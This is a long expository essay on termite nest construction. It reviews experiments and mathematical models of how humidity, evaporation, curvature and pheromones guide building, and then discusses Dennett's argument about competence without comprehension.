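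The proposal does help with an older disagreement. Some biologists had thought that dry air triggers building, but Howse found in 1966 that building slowed as the air became drier. Bardunias and colleagues suggest that dry air acts as a dead end, so a worker that cannot comfortably go on looks for somewhere to leave its load, and the feel of the surface then determines the exact spot. This would also explain why mounds expand in the wet season, while in drier months workers often fill a breach only until it is level with the surface.

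*Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* tested the idea on a robot that put down blocks according to humidity. The robot could keep extending its structure only as long as each new block came with water to renew the bubble of humid air. When drier air disturbed the bubble, the robot closed the tunnel instead of lengthening it. This shows that the mechanism can work, though not that termites use it. The mechanism combines a template with stigmergy, because the robot responds to a pattern of humidity that its own earlier work has changed.

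### Separating digging from building

Facchini and colleagues recorded picking up and putting down separately by supplying ready-made pellets. They pressed damp red clay into a disc five centimetres wide in a Petri dish. Water from wet cotton underneath rose through forty small holes in the bottom of the dish and kept the clay moist. They heated grey pellets left over from earlier experiments to 100 °C for an hour to destroy any scent, then scattered them in a ring on the disc.

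They then added 50 workers and 5 soldiers of *Coptotermes gestroi*, a wood-eating termite from South-East Asia, and photographed the dish every 20 seconds for at least a day. The grey pellets stood out against the red clay, so software could detect a dark spot where a termite had taken a pellet and a bright spot where it had left one.

In 16 trials, two clay pillars six millimetres high stood in the middle of the disc. The termites picked up pellets from all over the area where the researchers had scattered them, but put most of them down on the tips of the pillars and along the edge of the disc. They seldom visited the tips or the ground just beyond the edge, so time spent there doesn't explain the pattern. After adjusting for the time termites spent at each point, the likelihood of putting a pellet down reached values ten times those for picking one up.

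The tip of a pillar is both its highest and its most curved part. In 11 more trials, the team replaced the pillars with a wall six millimetres high and 12 millimetres long. The wall was the same height along its whole length, but its top was most curved at the two ends. In seven of these trials, the termites concentrated their pellets at the ends, which suggests that curvature mattered more than height. The termites were far from consistent, though, and in one trial they ignored the wall altogether.

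Some discs had neither pillars nor a wall. The paper mentions six such trials, although its table lists only five. The termites put most of their pellets along the edge of the disc. This would be surprising if they were responding to curvature, because the researchers had smoothed the edge down to meet the plastic, so a termite walking across it would feel hardly any curve.

However, the edge was a boundary between wet clay and a dry dish. To find out where water was evaporating fastest, the team prepared the same dishes without termites and supplied the clay with a solution of sodium bicarbonate (baking soda). Evaporating water leaves the salt behind, so the crust is thickest where evaporation is fastest. The crust formed on the edge of the disc and the tops of the pillars and walls, closely matching where termites had put their pellets.

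### Why a tip dries faster than a hollow

A thin layer of slow-moving air lies over any surface. *Moisture gradients form a vapor cycle within the viscous boundary layer*, by Soar, Amador and colleagues, describes how soil moisture and water vapour affect each other within this layer. Termites are small enough to live largely inside it, where vapour spreads mainly by diffusion.

Vapour from flat wet ground can only spread upwards. Vapour from the tip of a pillar can also spread sideways, so it escapes faster and the air close to the surface stays drier. The walls of a hollow also give off vapour, and the air between them stays damp.

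A wet ball in still air is the simplest case to calculate. Once conditions are steady, the same amount of vapour must cross every imaginary sphere around the ball each second. Larger spheres have more area, so the flow through each square millimetre gets weaker with distance. For a ball of radius a, the rate of evaporation at the surface is

J = D(c₁ − c₂) / a

where J is the water lost per second from each unit of area, D measures how quickly vapour diffuses, c₁ is the concentration of vapour at the wet surface and c₂ is the concentration far away. A ball of half the radius loses water twice as fast from each square millimetre. Since the curvature of a ball is 1/a, evaporation is proportional to curvature. The chemist Irving Langmuir worked this out for small drops in 1918.

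Facchini and colleagues scanned their clay pillars and walls and calculated the humidity around them on a computer. They set the humidity at 100% on the clay and 70% in the air above, as in the room. Humidity fell most steeply at the tips of the pillars and the upper corners of the wall, but the drop at those corners was only about 30% steeper than along the rest of the wall's top edge. This small difference may explain why the termites were less predictable when they had a wall. If the first few pellets happened to land elsewhere on the top, the termites could add later ones there.

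Termites may be able to detect these differences, because the humidity changes well within the length of a termite's body. The team estimated that it dropped by about 15 percentage points per millimetre over the flat part of the disc, and up to ten times as steeply at the tips. A close relative, *Coptotermes formosanus*, dies within a few days at a humidity of about 73% or less but survives well at 98%, so these insects would benefit from sensing dry air.

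Evaporation also explains the edge of the disc. A thin rim of wet clay beside dry plastic loses water quickly, just as the rim of a coffee drop does when it leaves a ring. Evaporation was high everywhere termites preferred to put pellets, but some of those places lacked noticeable curvature or height.

### Hollows for digging, tips for building

Calovi and colleagues found most activity in concave places, while the termites in the clay dishes built on convex ones. Facchini and colleagues argue that the two experiments measured different activities, and that the soil movement in the hollows came mainly from digging. Their own termites sometimes dug too, at the foot of the wall, where the surface is concave. In preliminary trials without loose pellets, digging usually began right above the holes that supplied water. If so, termites would dig where the ground is dampest and build where it dries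 fastest, and the two activities would not undo each other.

This fits Calovi and colleagues' results, but it is a reinterpretation of another team's data from another species. Nobody has confirmed it by recording digging and building separately on the printed surface. The deposits beside the pits also need explaining. Perhaps digging a pit leaves a raised rim, which is convex and would attract pellets even though the pit lies in a hollow.

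The humidity experiments are harder to reconcile with a simple preference for evaporation. Wet soil dries faster in air at 40% humidity than at 80%, yet the *Macrotermes* workers moved less soil in the drier air. Evaporation might affect where a worker puts its pellet, while the general dampness of the air affects whether it comes out to build. This would be consistent with Bardunias's dead end. Humidity falls steeply at the rim of a crest, so the edge of the humid bubble is also a place of strong evaporation. In very dry or windy air, workers would reach that edge before the rim.

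*Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* gives good evidence that termites put pellets where evaporation is strongest, and the journal *eLife* called the evidence "compelling" in its published assessment. It is less certain that termites sense the evaporation, because the team never changed it while keeping the shape and texture of the ground the same. At the edge of the disc, for example, clay also gives way to smooth plastic, and a termite might respond to that. Three of the discs with pillars dried out early by accident, and on two of them the termites put nothing along the edge. This is weak evidence that they respond to evaporation, because they also left the edge alone in four of the other 13 pillar trials.

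### What remains for pheromones

The termites in the clay dishes began with fresh clay and sterilised pellets, so they did not need a cement pheromone to choose where to start building. Their later choices are harder to interpret because workers had by then handled the pellets and could have added something to them. The clay also stayed moist throughout, which is not always true of a growing wall in nature. Facchini and colleagues suggest that when a wall gets no water from below, moisture in newly dropped pellets could keep evaporation going and lead termites to add more pellets there. They concede that this would be very hard to distinguish from a cement pheromone, since in both cases termites add soil where soil is fresh, and the effect fades as it dries.

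Even if there is no cement pheromone, other scents could still guide termites to a building site, keep them there or, like the queen's, mark out a zone for building. Bardunias and colleagues themselves think *Macrotermes* workers follow scent trails to the site, where humidity and touch then guide them.

### From a dish to a mound

The trials with sterilised pellets involved 50 workers on five centimetres of clay, whereas a colony of *C. gestroi* has between 100,000 and four million termites. The species doesn't build a large mound. Its nest is usually underground and contains a scaffold of connected pillars, so building on the tips of pillars is normal for it. But the experiments provide no direct evidence of how *Macrotermes* makes a chimney or a ridged outer wall. Facchini and colleagues expect real nests to require more complex rules than the one they tested.

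Different termite species may share basic building rules. In their review *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, Mizumoto and Bourguignon (2020) examine shelter tubes, the covered walkways that many termites build between pieces of wood. Some species that never use these tubes in the wild can still build them in suitable conditions. Mizumoto and Bourguignon propose that most termites inherited the same building rules, and that differences in behaviour and surroundings produce different structures. If so, findings from *Coptotermes* may be relevant to *Macrotermes*. But two species could both build tubes while responding to different cues, or weighting the same cues differently.

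Species also differ in how their workers move, which affects the cues they encounter. Kikuchi, Bourguignon and Mizumoto (2025), in *Nesting strategy reflects individual worker movement in termites*, filmed single workers of five species for an hour each in empty dishes. Workers of the three species that forage outside their nests walked farther for their size and spent more time near the wall of the dish than workers of the two that spend their lives in one piece of wood. The foraging species also differed from one another, with *C. formosanus* pausing unusually rarely and briefly. The workers had nothing to build with, so the study cannot show whether these differences affect where soil ends up.

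## How can local responses produce a whole structure without a plan?

A worker that drops its pellet where wet soil dries fastest determines the position of only that pellet, but a nest has features made of many pellets, such as evenly spaced pillars or stacked floors. To find out how these could arise, researchers write a rule for the workers, usually as equations, and calculate what a large number of workers following it would build. If the calculation produces pillars, the rule is enough to make them. This doesn't show that termites follow the rule, and some of the best-known models depend on a scent that nobody has found.

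### Pillars on a flat floor

In 1977 the Belgian researcher Jean-Louis Deneubourg turned Grassé's account of stigmergy into equations, which Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues restated in *A model for the emergence of pillars, walls and royal chambers in termite nests* (1998). The model assumes a cement pheromone, an explanation that later experiments have weakened. It is still useful because the same process would make pillars with any attractive signal that fresh soil gives off, as long as the signal spreads a short way and then fades.

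The model follows three quantities at every point of a flat floor. C is the density of termites carrying soil, P is the amount of deposited soil that still gives off pheromone, and H is the concentration of pheromone in the air just above. They change over time as follows:

∂C/∂t = F − k₁C + Dc∇²C − g∇·(C∇H)

∂P/∂t = k₁C − k₂P

∂H/∂t = k₂P − k₄H + Dh∇²H

In the first equation, F is the flow of loaded termites onto each unit of floor, and it is the same everywhere. The termites drop their loads at the rate k₁, after which they no longer count towards C. The term with Dc describes aimless wandering, which thins out crowds. The last term describes the drift of loaded termites towards stronger scent, which is faster where the scent rises more steeply, and g measures how strongly they respond.

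In the second equation, soil arrives as termites drop it and loses its scent at the rate k₂. Soil without scent no longer counts toward P but stays on the floor, so a pillar's height depends on all the soil termites have dropped there. In the third equation, scent from the soil enters the air, disappears at the rate k₄ and diffuses at a speed set by Dh.

None of the model's terms represents a pillar or the distance between pillars. The termites in the model drop their pellets at the same rate, k₁, on a heap as on bare floor. Soil piles up on heaps only because loaded termites gather there. Petersen and colleagues found similar behavior in real workers, which linger on recently handled soil.

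If the soil lies in an even layer, its scent is even too, and no direction attracts termites more than any other. But chance will always give some spot a few extra pellets. More scent then rises from that spot, and nearby termites carrying soil move towards it and drop their loads, which adds still more scent. The spot grows into a pillar if this attraction is strong enough to overcome the termites' wandering and the spreading and fading of the scent.

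The same process keeps pillars apart. A growing heap draws loaded termites from the floor around it, leaving too little soil nearby for a new heap to start easily. Farther away the supply is normal, and another heap can grow. Two heaps that start very close together compete for the same termites or merge, while a wide gap leaves enough loaded termites in the middle to start a third. The pillars end up roughly evenly spaced without any termite measuring the gaps.

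### How much attraction is enough?

Whether the even layer breaks up depends on g, the strength of attraction. To find the critical value, imagine that the soil has very slight ripples, and ask how strong the attraction must be for them neither to grow nor to fade. For ripples with wavenumber q, which is 2π divided by the distance between crests, the three equations reduce to

gF = (k₁ + Dc q²)(k₄ + Dh q²) / q²

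Widely spaced ripples need a strong attraction, because the scent rises so gently from trough to crest that termites drop their loads before they get far. Closely spaced ripples need a strong attraction too, because wandering and diffusion blur them. Some distance in between needs the least, and that minimum is the threshold for building pillars:

g = (√(k₄Dc) + √(k₁Dh))² / F

With k₁ = k₄ = 0.8888, Dc = 0.01, Dh = 0.000625 and F = 3, in arbitrary units, the two square roots are 0.0943 and 0.0236. Their sum is 0.1178. Squaring this gives 0.0139, and dividing by F gives a threshold of about 0.00463.

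The spacing depends on how far the termites and the scent travel. With these numbers, a loaded termite typically wanders about 0.106 length units before it drops its pellet (the square root of Dc/k₁), and the scent spreads about 0.027 units before it disappears (the square root of Dh/k₄). The ripples that grow first have crests about 0.33 units apart, which is 2π times the geometric mean of those two distances. A heap therefore attracts termites over a short range and depletes their supply over a longer one.

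If fewer loaded termites arrive, so that F is 2, the threshold rises to about 0.0069. Termites with an attraction of 0.005 would build pillars when F is 3 but not when it is 2, even though each termite behaves the same way in both cases. When F is 2, they would still carry and drop soil, but it would form an even layer. Pillars become possible for these termites when F passes about 2.8.

Bruinsma found that real termites each built more when they were in a larger group. Workers made about 0.2 deposits each in groups of 20 and about 2.5 each in groups of 80. The totals were about 4 and 200 deposits, so four times as many workers made about fifty times as many deposits. If the workers had ignored both each other and each other's soil, each would have made about the same number in both groups.

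Bruinsma's result doesn't directly test Deneubourg's equations, although people often cite such results in support of threshold models. In the model, every loaded termite eventually drops its pellet, so the amount of soil deposited over time equals the amount carried in. Lowering the flow of loaded termites changes how the soil is arranged but not how much each termite deposits. Bruinsma's groups differed in how much each worker deposited, which the model takes as given. Perhaps workers in small groups picked up less soil, since Green and colleagues found that workers join in digging where others are already digging. If so, the flow of loaded termites would rise faster than group size, and a growing colony would cross the threshold more abruptly.

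### Walls from the same behaviour

Bonabeau and colleagues next added a steady air current to their model without changing the termites' behavior. This added one term to the equation for H, representing the scent's movement downwind. Under suitable conditions, the pillars turned into walls.

In still air, the scent of a heap is strongest on the heap itself. A current carries the scent to one side, so termites gather in the plume and extend the heap downwind. The ripples explain why this produces long walls and not just smeared pillars. When ripples run parallel to the current, the air carries scent from one part of a crest to another part of the same crest, so the ripples grow as easily as in still air. When they lie across the current, the air carries scent from the crests into the troughs, so they grow only if termites are more strongly attracted to the scent. Termites whose attraction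 is just above the still-air threshold can therefore build only along the current.

In the model, termites follow the same routine whether they build pillars in a sheltered chamber or walls in a draughty passage. Adding a scent trail produces galleries, and adding a queen's scent produces a royal chamber, again without a new response. Bonabeau and colleagues suggest that a real nest could develop through a series of such changes, because each stage of building alters the air currents, traffic and scents that affect the next. The complexity of the finished nest would then partly reflect its history.

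### Building by curvature

A model of termite building can leave out pheromones and even the termites themselves. *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features of arboreal termite nests* (Facchini, Lazarescu and colleagues, 2020) treats a nest as a substance that grows by itself, like a crystal. It models the tree nests of *Nasutitermes*, which have no separate chambers and look much the same throughout, with thin walls that bend, split and join. In the 1970s a researcher named Jones watched termites enlarge such nests in the laboratory and found that they always added material to the edges of existing walls. Because an edge is sharply curved, the nest in the model grows wherever its surface bulges outwards and shrinks wherever it curves inwards.

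Every point in the model has a value f between 0 for empty space and 1 for solid wall, and the surface of the nest lies where f is 0.5. The value changes according to a single equation:

∂f/∂t = −f(1 − f)d∇²f − ∇⁴f

The quantity −∇²f stands in for curvature and is large at a tip or an edge. The number d sets how strongly curvature drives growth. The factor f(1 − f) is zero in open air and deep inside a wall, so this growth happens only at the surface. The final term smooths out fine detail. It represents the finite size of the pellets, the scattered efforts of thousands of workers, and the smoothing that Jones saw workers do.

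The response to curvature sharpens bumps and smoothing flattens them, and together they favour features of one size. Slight ripples of wavenumber q grow at the rate dq²/4 − q⁴, which is greatest when the crests are 2π√(8/d) apart. Quadrupling d therefore halves the distance between walls.

In real *Nasutitermes* nests, this distance is about the size of a termite's body, which suggests that termites use their bodies as a gauge. Facchini and colleagues point out that a regular gap can appear without a gauge. But their model can't explain why the gap matches a termite's size, because the researchers choose the value of d.

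One simulation started with a rough half-sphere at the bottom of an empty box. The half-sphere grew outwards, its walls branching and merging, while the older parts inside hardly changed, though nothing in the equation held them fixed. When the walls approached a boundary where the researchers had forbidden growth, the tips joined into a roof with scattered holes, which slowly filled. All tree-dwelling *Nasutitermes* nests have a thin outer crust, and in some species it is poorly connected to the rest of the nest, like the simulated roof.

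The team also scanned pieces of real nests from Australia and Guyana, at a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre, and compared the curvature of their walls with that of the simulated ones. Both had many saddle-shaped surfaces, which curve up in one direction and down in the other. The model should produce saddles because their two curvatures can cancel, and growth stops where they do. One real fragment had nearly the same mix of curvatures as a random surface with a typical spacing. The researchers take this as a sign that no overall design lies behind the walls. This reading is fair for the pieces they scanned, but they acknowledge that the pieces were too small to show how a whole nest fits together.

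The model also does not naturally produce the chambers and pillars of *Apicotermes* or *Cubitermes* nests, and it smooths away anything much finer than a wall, including the pores that let gas through. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* later tested the model more directly on three-dimensional scans of the clay pillars and walls from the dish experiments. The simulated growth began where the termites had put most of their pellets. Because the team had adjusted d to suit the thickness of the clay features, this result supports the model's predictions of where building starts, but not of the scale of what is built.

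### Odour, air and the shape of the mound

Curvature varies over millimetres, so it doesn't help explain why a mound stops growing at two metres. In 2019 Ocko, Heyde and Mahadevan proposed a model of the mound's outer shape, building on the airflow measurements in India and Namibia. The model uses an odour that the colony gives off in the nest and doesn't require a special scent in the pellets. Diffusion and moving air carry the odour through the porous mound. Workers extend the surface where the odour is above a threshold and stop where it falls to that level.

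A much simpler case than theirs shows how this can limit the size of a mound. If the nest gives off odour at a steady rate, and the odour spreads only by diffusion, evenly in all directions through uniform soil, it will be half as strong at two metres from its source as at one. The colony would then build outwards until the odour at the surface fell to the threshold, and a colony that gave off twice as much odour would build twice as far out. The mound would suit the size of the colony without any termite knowing either size.

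In a real mound, moving air carries odour much faster than diffusion does. The air brings more odour to some parts of the surface than to others, and workers build where there is more. The new soil changes how the mound heats up and where air can flow, so the odour moves elsewhere and workers start building there.

*How termite mounds get their shape* (2019), a news article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that the model generates a wide range of typical mound shapes, including tall, narrow ones and small, compact ones. The shape depends on physical conditions and how the termites behave. The model doesn't require termites to aim at cooling the mound, though the article's description of them adjusting it "to reduce temperature" suggests that they do. Building can change the mound's temperature without the workers responding to that change.

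Carbon dioxide was almost evenly mixed through the mounds of *M. michaelseni* measured in Namibia, which raises a difficulty for this account. If the odour mixed as thoroughly, it would be about equally strong all over the inside of the wall and would do little to guide workers to build in one place rather than another. The odour might behave differently, for instance by breaking down or sticking to soil, but nobody can check this until someone identifies what it is.

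The model makes testable predictions about how mounds should respond to changes in the daily temperature cycle or the colony's odour. Korb and Linsenmair's tree-felling experiment comes close to testing the first. Felling the trees let in more sun, which would have increased the temperature swings, and the termites reshaped their mounds. But the experiment came years before the model, and more sun also dries the soil, which could have affected the building in other ways.

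### Floors and ramps

The African termite *Apicotermes lamani* builds one of the most orderly nests known, with regularly spaced floors connected by ramps. Some ramps are straight, and others spiral through several storeys like those in a parking garage. Harvard SEAS's *Constructing termite turrets without a blueprint* describes how Heyde, Guo and colleagues explained this layout in 2021. They scanned two nests and measured the floor spacing and ramp arrangement. Then they wrote equations that treat mud, termites and pheromone-carrying air as three fluids flowing through one another. Termites move mud in response to the pheromone, and the mud changes where the pheromone can go.

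The equations produced evenly spaced floors and both kinds of ramp, with statistics consistent with those of the real nests. *Morphogenesis of termite mounds*, an earlier conference paper by Heyde, Ocko and Mahadevan, reported floors, pillars and spiral ramps from an extension of the mound-shape model.

Spiral ramps that look designed can form by accident from a pattern of layers. Layers that start to form in different parts of a nest won't always be at the same height. Where a floor on one side meets a gap on the other, a slope can join them. If the mismatch adds up to exactly one storey around some point, the slope becomes a spiral. Crystals sometimes have the same fault in their layers of atoms.

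Guo, Theraulaz and others had produced ramps earlier by simulating individual termites. *Can we identify general architectural principles that impact the collective behaviour of both human and animal systems?* explains that the simulated termites moved earth from the floor of a gallery to its ceiling. The researchers took a model of nest building by an ant, *Lasius niger*, and changed its parameters until it produced the spiral structure of an *Apicotermes* nest. Ants and termites are not close relatives, so very different insects might build by similar rules with different settings. Alternatively, many different rules may produce ramps. Both this simulation and the 2021 equations assume a building pheromone, so the ramps they produce are not evidence that one exists.

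### A robot that builds by humidity

Equations and simulations contain only the physics their authors put in. *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* used real air and water. With live termites, it is hard to separate the effect of humidity from the effects of other cues, because a breeze that dries the air also stirs it and blows away carbon dioxide. The researchers could be sure that humidity alone determined when their robot dropped a block.

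The robot worked at the open end of a short tunnel, between two parallel walls. The floor was unglazed ceramic tile, wet inside the tunnel and dry beyond it. The robot picked up a foam block at the back, turned towards the opening and moved forward in small steps, measuring humidity six millimetres above the floor. When the relative humidity fell below 75%, it put the block down against a wall or an earlier block and went back for another. It dripped water as it moved, to stand in for the moisture that termites bring in their soil. The tiles lost 0.75 grams of water an hour, close to the 0.6 grams the team measured for clay-rich soil like that of Namibian mounds.

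Each trial ended after 14 blocks, or sooner if no opening wider than five centimetres remained. The team ran at least six trials under each condition. The robot lengthened the tunnel in still air, but closed it off when a fan blew across the opening or when its water tank was empty. *M. michaelseni* behaves similarly. It does most of its building on the mound surface on rainy-season nights, when the soil is wet and the air is usually still.

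The robot's stored setting of 75% applies only to the air at its sensor. Whether the tunnel gets longer or closes depends on where the air reaches that value, and the robot has no setting for that location.

The trials show that humidity is a sufficient cue for when to drop a block, but not that it is enough to build a tunnel, because the robot didn't rely on humidity alone. People handed it the blocks and slid a transparent lid forward after each trip so that the tunnel's roof kept up with its walls. The robot found its way by camera, using a landmark at the back of the tunnel, and its program required each block to touch something already there.

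### Rules that work and rules that termites use

Marais thought there had to be an architect because he could not see how workers carrying single grains could otherwise produce a tower. The termites in Deneubourg's model produce regular pillars without one. Because the model's rule is sufficient to produce them, it refutes the claim that regular pillars require an architect, even if real termites have no cement pheromone and the model is wrong about them in every detail.

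The refutation applies only to the structures that the models produce, which include pillars, walls, floors, ramps and the rough outline of a mound. None of the models described here produces a complete *Macrotermes* mound with a working chimney, ducts, fungus chambers and royal cell. It is reasonable to expect that similar processes account for the rest, but the models have not yet shown this.

Different rules can produce the same structure, so comparing finished structures is not enough to show which rule termites use. A pheromone can produce regular pillars in a simulation, and a response to moisture might too. Most of the models also contain numbers that nobody has measured in termites, which makes it easier to match a nest. A better test is a situation in which two rules predict different results. The smoothed edge of the clay disc, for example, had little curvature for a termite to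 feel but strong evaporation, and termites built there.

### Where the information is

In Deneubourg's model, the pillars stand a third of a unit apart because of how readily the termites drop pellets, how they wander, and how quickly the scent spreads and fades. No single number in the model represents the spacing. The termites could inherit their readiness to drop pellets and their way of wandering, while the spread and fading of the scent depend on its chemistry and on the air. Whether pillars form at all also depends on how strongly the scent attracts the termites and how many loaded workers arrive. Which spots become pillars depends on where the first few pellets happen to fall.

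The pillar spacing differs from a represented goal because nothing in the termites would restore it if one of these numbers changed. If the scent diffused sixteen times as fast, for example, the first pillars to form would stand twice as far apart, provided that the termites' attraction was strong enough for them to build any. A mason whose drawing specified the old spacing would notice the difference and correct it.

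The half-finished structure affects where workers put the next pellet, but what they end up building also depends on how they respond to the structure and how the air carries scent or moisture. If either changed, a heap of soil that would have become an arch or a wall could grow into something else.

Not all simple rules work well. Slezak and Hagh (2026), in *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures*, simulated builders inspired by tent caterpillars, which make communal nests of silk. Each builder laid straight threads between two branches, had no memory and could sense only what lay within a fixed distance. When the builders placed threads at random, coverage of the available area rose quickly, then levelled off. Even a builder that could sense across the full length of a branch covered only about 85% of the area, and for most sensing distances the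 results varied a good deal between runs.

Slezak and Hagh then changed the rules, for example by having builders estimate a property of the nearby web and compare it with a threshold before deciding whether to build or move on. With suitable rules, they could bring coverage, thread density and the curvature of the web's front close to values chosen in advance. Only the researchers could see the whole web, and they judged each rule by the average and spread of 100 simulated webs. People who program robots to build to a user's specification likewise begin with the result they want. Nobody chose the termites' responses, which they inherit from earlier colonies whose nests were good enough for those colonies to survive and reproduce.

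## What is competence without comprehension, and do termites show it?

In models, workers that respond only to their immediate surroundings can produce pillars, floors and ramps. Daniel Dennett drew a general lesson about minds from cases like this. He argued that most living things are good at what they do without understanding what it is for, and that understanding is a late product of such competence. People tend to assume instead that anyone who does a difficult thing well must understand it, and they send children to school in the hope that skill will follow from understanding.

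### Darwin's inversion and Turing's

The argument for competence without comprehension starts from an 1868 criticism by Robert Beverly MacKenzie, who wrote that Darwin's theory amounted to the absurd claim that a maker could produce a flawless machine without knowing how. MacKenzie called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it credited Absolute Ignorance with what had been attributed to an all-knowing creator. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), agrees with this description but doesn't think it counts against the theory. Variants that reproduce better become more common, and over enough generations this can produce an eye or a wing without anything in the process understanding what is being made.

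In his 2012 Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett finds a similar inversion in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. At the time, "computers" were clerks who calculated tables for navigation and gunnery, and they had to understand arithmetic. Turing showed how to remove the need for understanding by breaking each task into steps so simple that a clerk's next action depended only on the symbols in view and the clerk's current "state of mind". For example, a clerk might struggle to tell a row of eleven nines from a row of ten, but can cross off one digit from each row in turn until one row runs out. A machine can carry out steps this simple without understanding arithmetic.

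Turing's clerk sees only a small part of the page and writes down intermediate results instead of remembering them, so what is already on the paper prompts the next step. The existing structure of the mound similarly prompts Grassé's termite.

Dennett calls the two inversions "sibling species" in his *Comment on Schliesser* (2018), but Darwin's is about how a design can arise without understanding, and Turing's is about how one can be carried out without it. A pocket calculator adds without understanding addition, though the engineers who designed it did understand it. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest without knowing why, and the routine had no designer who knew either. The behaviour still has a good reason, which is that the cuckoo gets more food. Dennett calls this kind of reason a free-floating rationale.

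### The mound and the church

In a 2013 talk at Oxford, Dennett showed side-by-side photographs of an Australian termite mound and the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. They look much alike, but Dennett stressed how differently they came about. Gaudí had blueprints and manifestos, and he gave orders to people who gave orders to others. In an interview excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Evolution of the mind* (2017), Dennett describes the church as having "a charismatic boss who thought it out in advance". The termite queen gives no orders, and each worker responds to local triggers in inherited ways.

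Dennett returns to the comparison in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, his 2017 book on the evolution of minds. Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) quotes the book's remark that there is "no architect termite".

Dennett used the photographs to ask how a brain organised like a termite colony could think like an architect. Gaudí's brain was a huge collection of neurons, each with even less understanding than a termite, and no neuron was in charge of the rest. Dennett answered that people pick up words and other "thinking tools" from one another through culture, and that these tools make it possible to plan a church.

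The photographs illustrate the contrast vividly, but they are not evidence for it, since a stalagmite can also look like a spire. A mound is comparable to a building because its parts serve its occupants, which only measurements can establish. The direct measurements of airflow came from species in India and Namibia, not from the Australian cathedral termite that Dennett liked to cite.

Another objection is that the comparison overstates Gaudí's foresight. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, argues that people credit human designers with far too much foresight. He cites a study of 470 violins, which found that the sound holes changed gradually over centuries, from simple circles in medieval fiddles to the long f-shaped slits of the great Italian instruments. The longer holes made the violins louder. The pattern was consistent with small copying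 errors followed by a preference for the instruments that sounded better, which would not require any maker to have the final shape in mind.

Dennett could accept most of this. In the Oxford talk he described boatbuilders who copy the boats that come back from sea. Their boats become more seaworthy whether or not their theories about boats are right. He also drew a diagram with blind trial and error in one corner and designers like Gaudí in the opposite one, and put the termites' castle in between. If Gaudí belongs closer to trial and error than Dennett thought, he differs less from the termites, but that does not mean the termites understand any more.

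### The argument in steps

Dennett does not set out the termite case as a formal argument. It could run as follows:

1. A termite mound is a complex structure whose parts work together to the colony's benefit.
2. Termites build the mound by responding to local conditions, and no termite understands the mound or why its features are useful.
3. Nothing else that understands the mound directs the termites while they build.
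4. The termites' responses came about through natural selection, which understands nothing.
5. Therefore, a complex and useful structure can come about without anyone understanding it, either during construction or beforehand.

The argument is valid as long as "anyone" covers every builder, supervisor and designer. One good case is enough to establish the conclusion, because the conclusion is only about what can happen. It does not follow that useful structures usually come about this way, or that any particular structure did.

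People who cite the termites often treat three claims as one: that the builders do not understand what they build, that no one who understood it designed it, and that understanding arises from parts that have none. Someone can consistently accept one and reject another. A creationist can agree that termites do not understand what they are doing and still believe that God does. According to Dennett's 2009 paper, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris fully accepts that natural selection produces adaptations but thinks that human minds also required the intelligence of a Christian God.

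Termites give the most direct support to the claim about builders, because researchers have run experiments on where workers put their pellets and modeled what such workers would build.

Termites are much weaker evidence that there was no designer. The robot that placed blocks according to humidity had no more concept of a tunnel than a termite has, but a team of engineers had chosen its threshold and written its program. Watching the robot would not reveal this, and watching termites likewise cannot show where their responses came from. For that, Dennett needs the general evidence for evolution by natural selection, which is very strong, though little of it comes from termites.

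The mound gives hardly any support to the claim that understanding arises from parts that lack it, because a mound is not an example of understanding. It shows at most that many simple workers can together do something that none of them could do alone. Dennett supports the claim with other examples. In *Resumen de From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2018), his own summary of the book, he compares understanding to colour, since a tomato-sized thing can be red although its atoms have no colour. In the 2009 paper, he points out that living cells consist of lifeless molecules and asks why comprehension should be the one exception.

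These comparisons make the claim plausible but don't explain how it could be true. Dennett writes in his summary that uncomprehending competences can deliver comprehension "given the right organization", so an explanation would have to specify that organisation, which a termite colony presumably lacks. In a passage Dennett quotes, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose doubts that natural selection could evolve algorithms capable of conscious judgement. He could accept the whole account of termites and still hold that doubt.

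### How much does a worker understand?

The premise about what termites understand is the most open to testing. Dennett treated understanding as a matter of degree, and wrote in the Atlantic essay that there is "no principled line above which true comprehension is to be found". A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" only partly understands the sentence, and Dennett said he only partly understood E = mc². He used the word "sorta" for such cases. In his terms, a computer's processor sorta understands the command to add, in the minimal sense that it reliably adds when it gets the command.

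This makes the slogan "competence without comprehension" slightly misleading. In the 2009 paper, Dennett says that the more competent a device becomes, the less convincing it is to insist that it has no comprehension at all. He also qualifies his description of termites, calling their cooperation "almost mindless" in a passage from the end of the 2017 book that Bownds (2017) reproduces in *Termite castles, human minds, and Daniel Dennett*.

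Calling individual termites "mindless" overlooks some of their abilities. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* notes that they guide their behaviour partly by memory and by proprioception, the sense of how one's own body is positioned and moving. An animal that keeps track of its own turns can hold a course in a dark tunnel without a scent trail. The paper adds that biologists do not think these abilities are enough to explain how termites build nests.

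Workers also differ in size, age and readiness to dig, but these differences do not show understanding. Two thermostats with different settings will behave differently in the same room, though neither understands temperature.

Flexibility would be a better sign of comprehension. If a worker's usual action stopped working and the worker found another way to get the same effect, this would suggest that it has some grasp of what the action is for. The *Zootermopsis* workers Howse studied show a very modest version of this when they test whether a particle has stuck before letting go of it. In Dennett's terms, such a worker "sorta" understands that the particle is fixed.

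Two observations suggest that termites do not know what the mound as a whole is for, but neither is decisive. Bruinsma's termite workers built walls around a queen that was already dead, and Marais saw termites build turrets that endangered the colony. However, a builder who understood royal chambers could still fail to notice that the queen had died, and people who understand towers have built useless ones.

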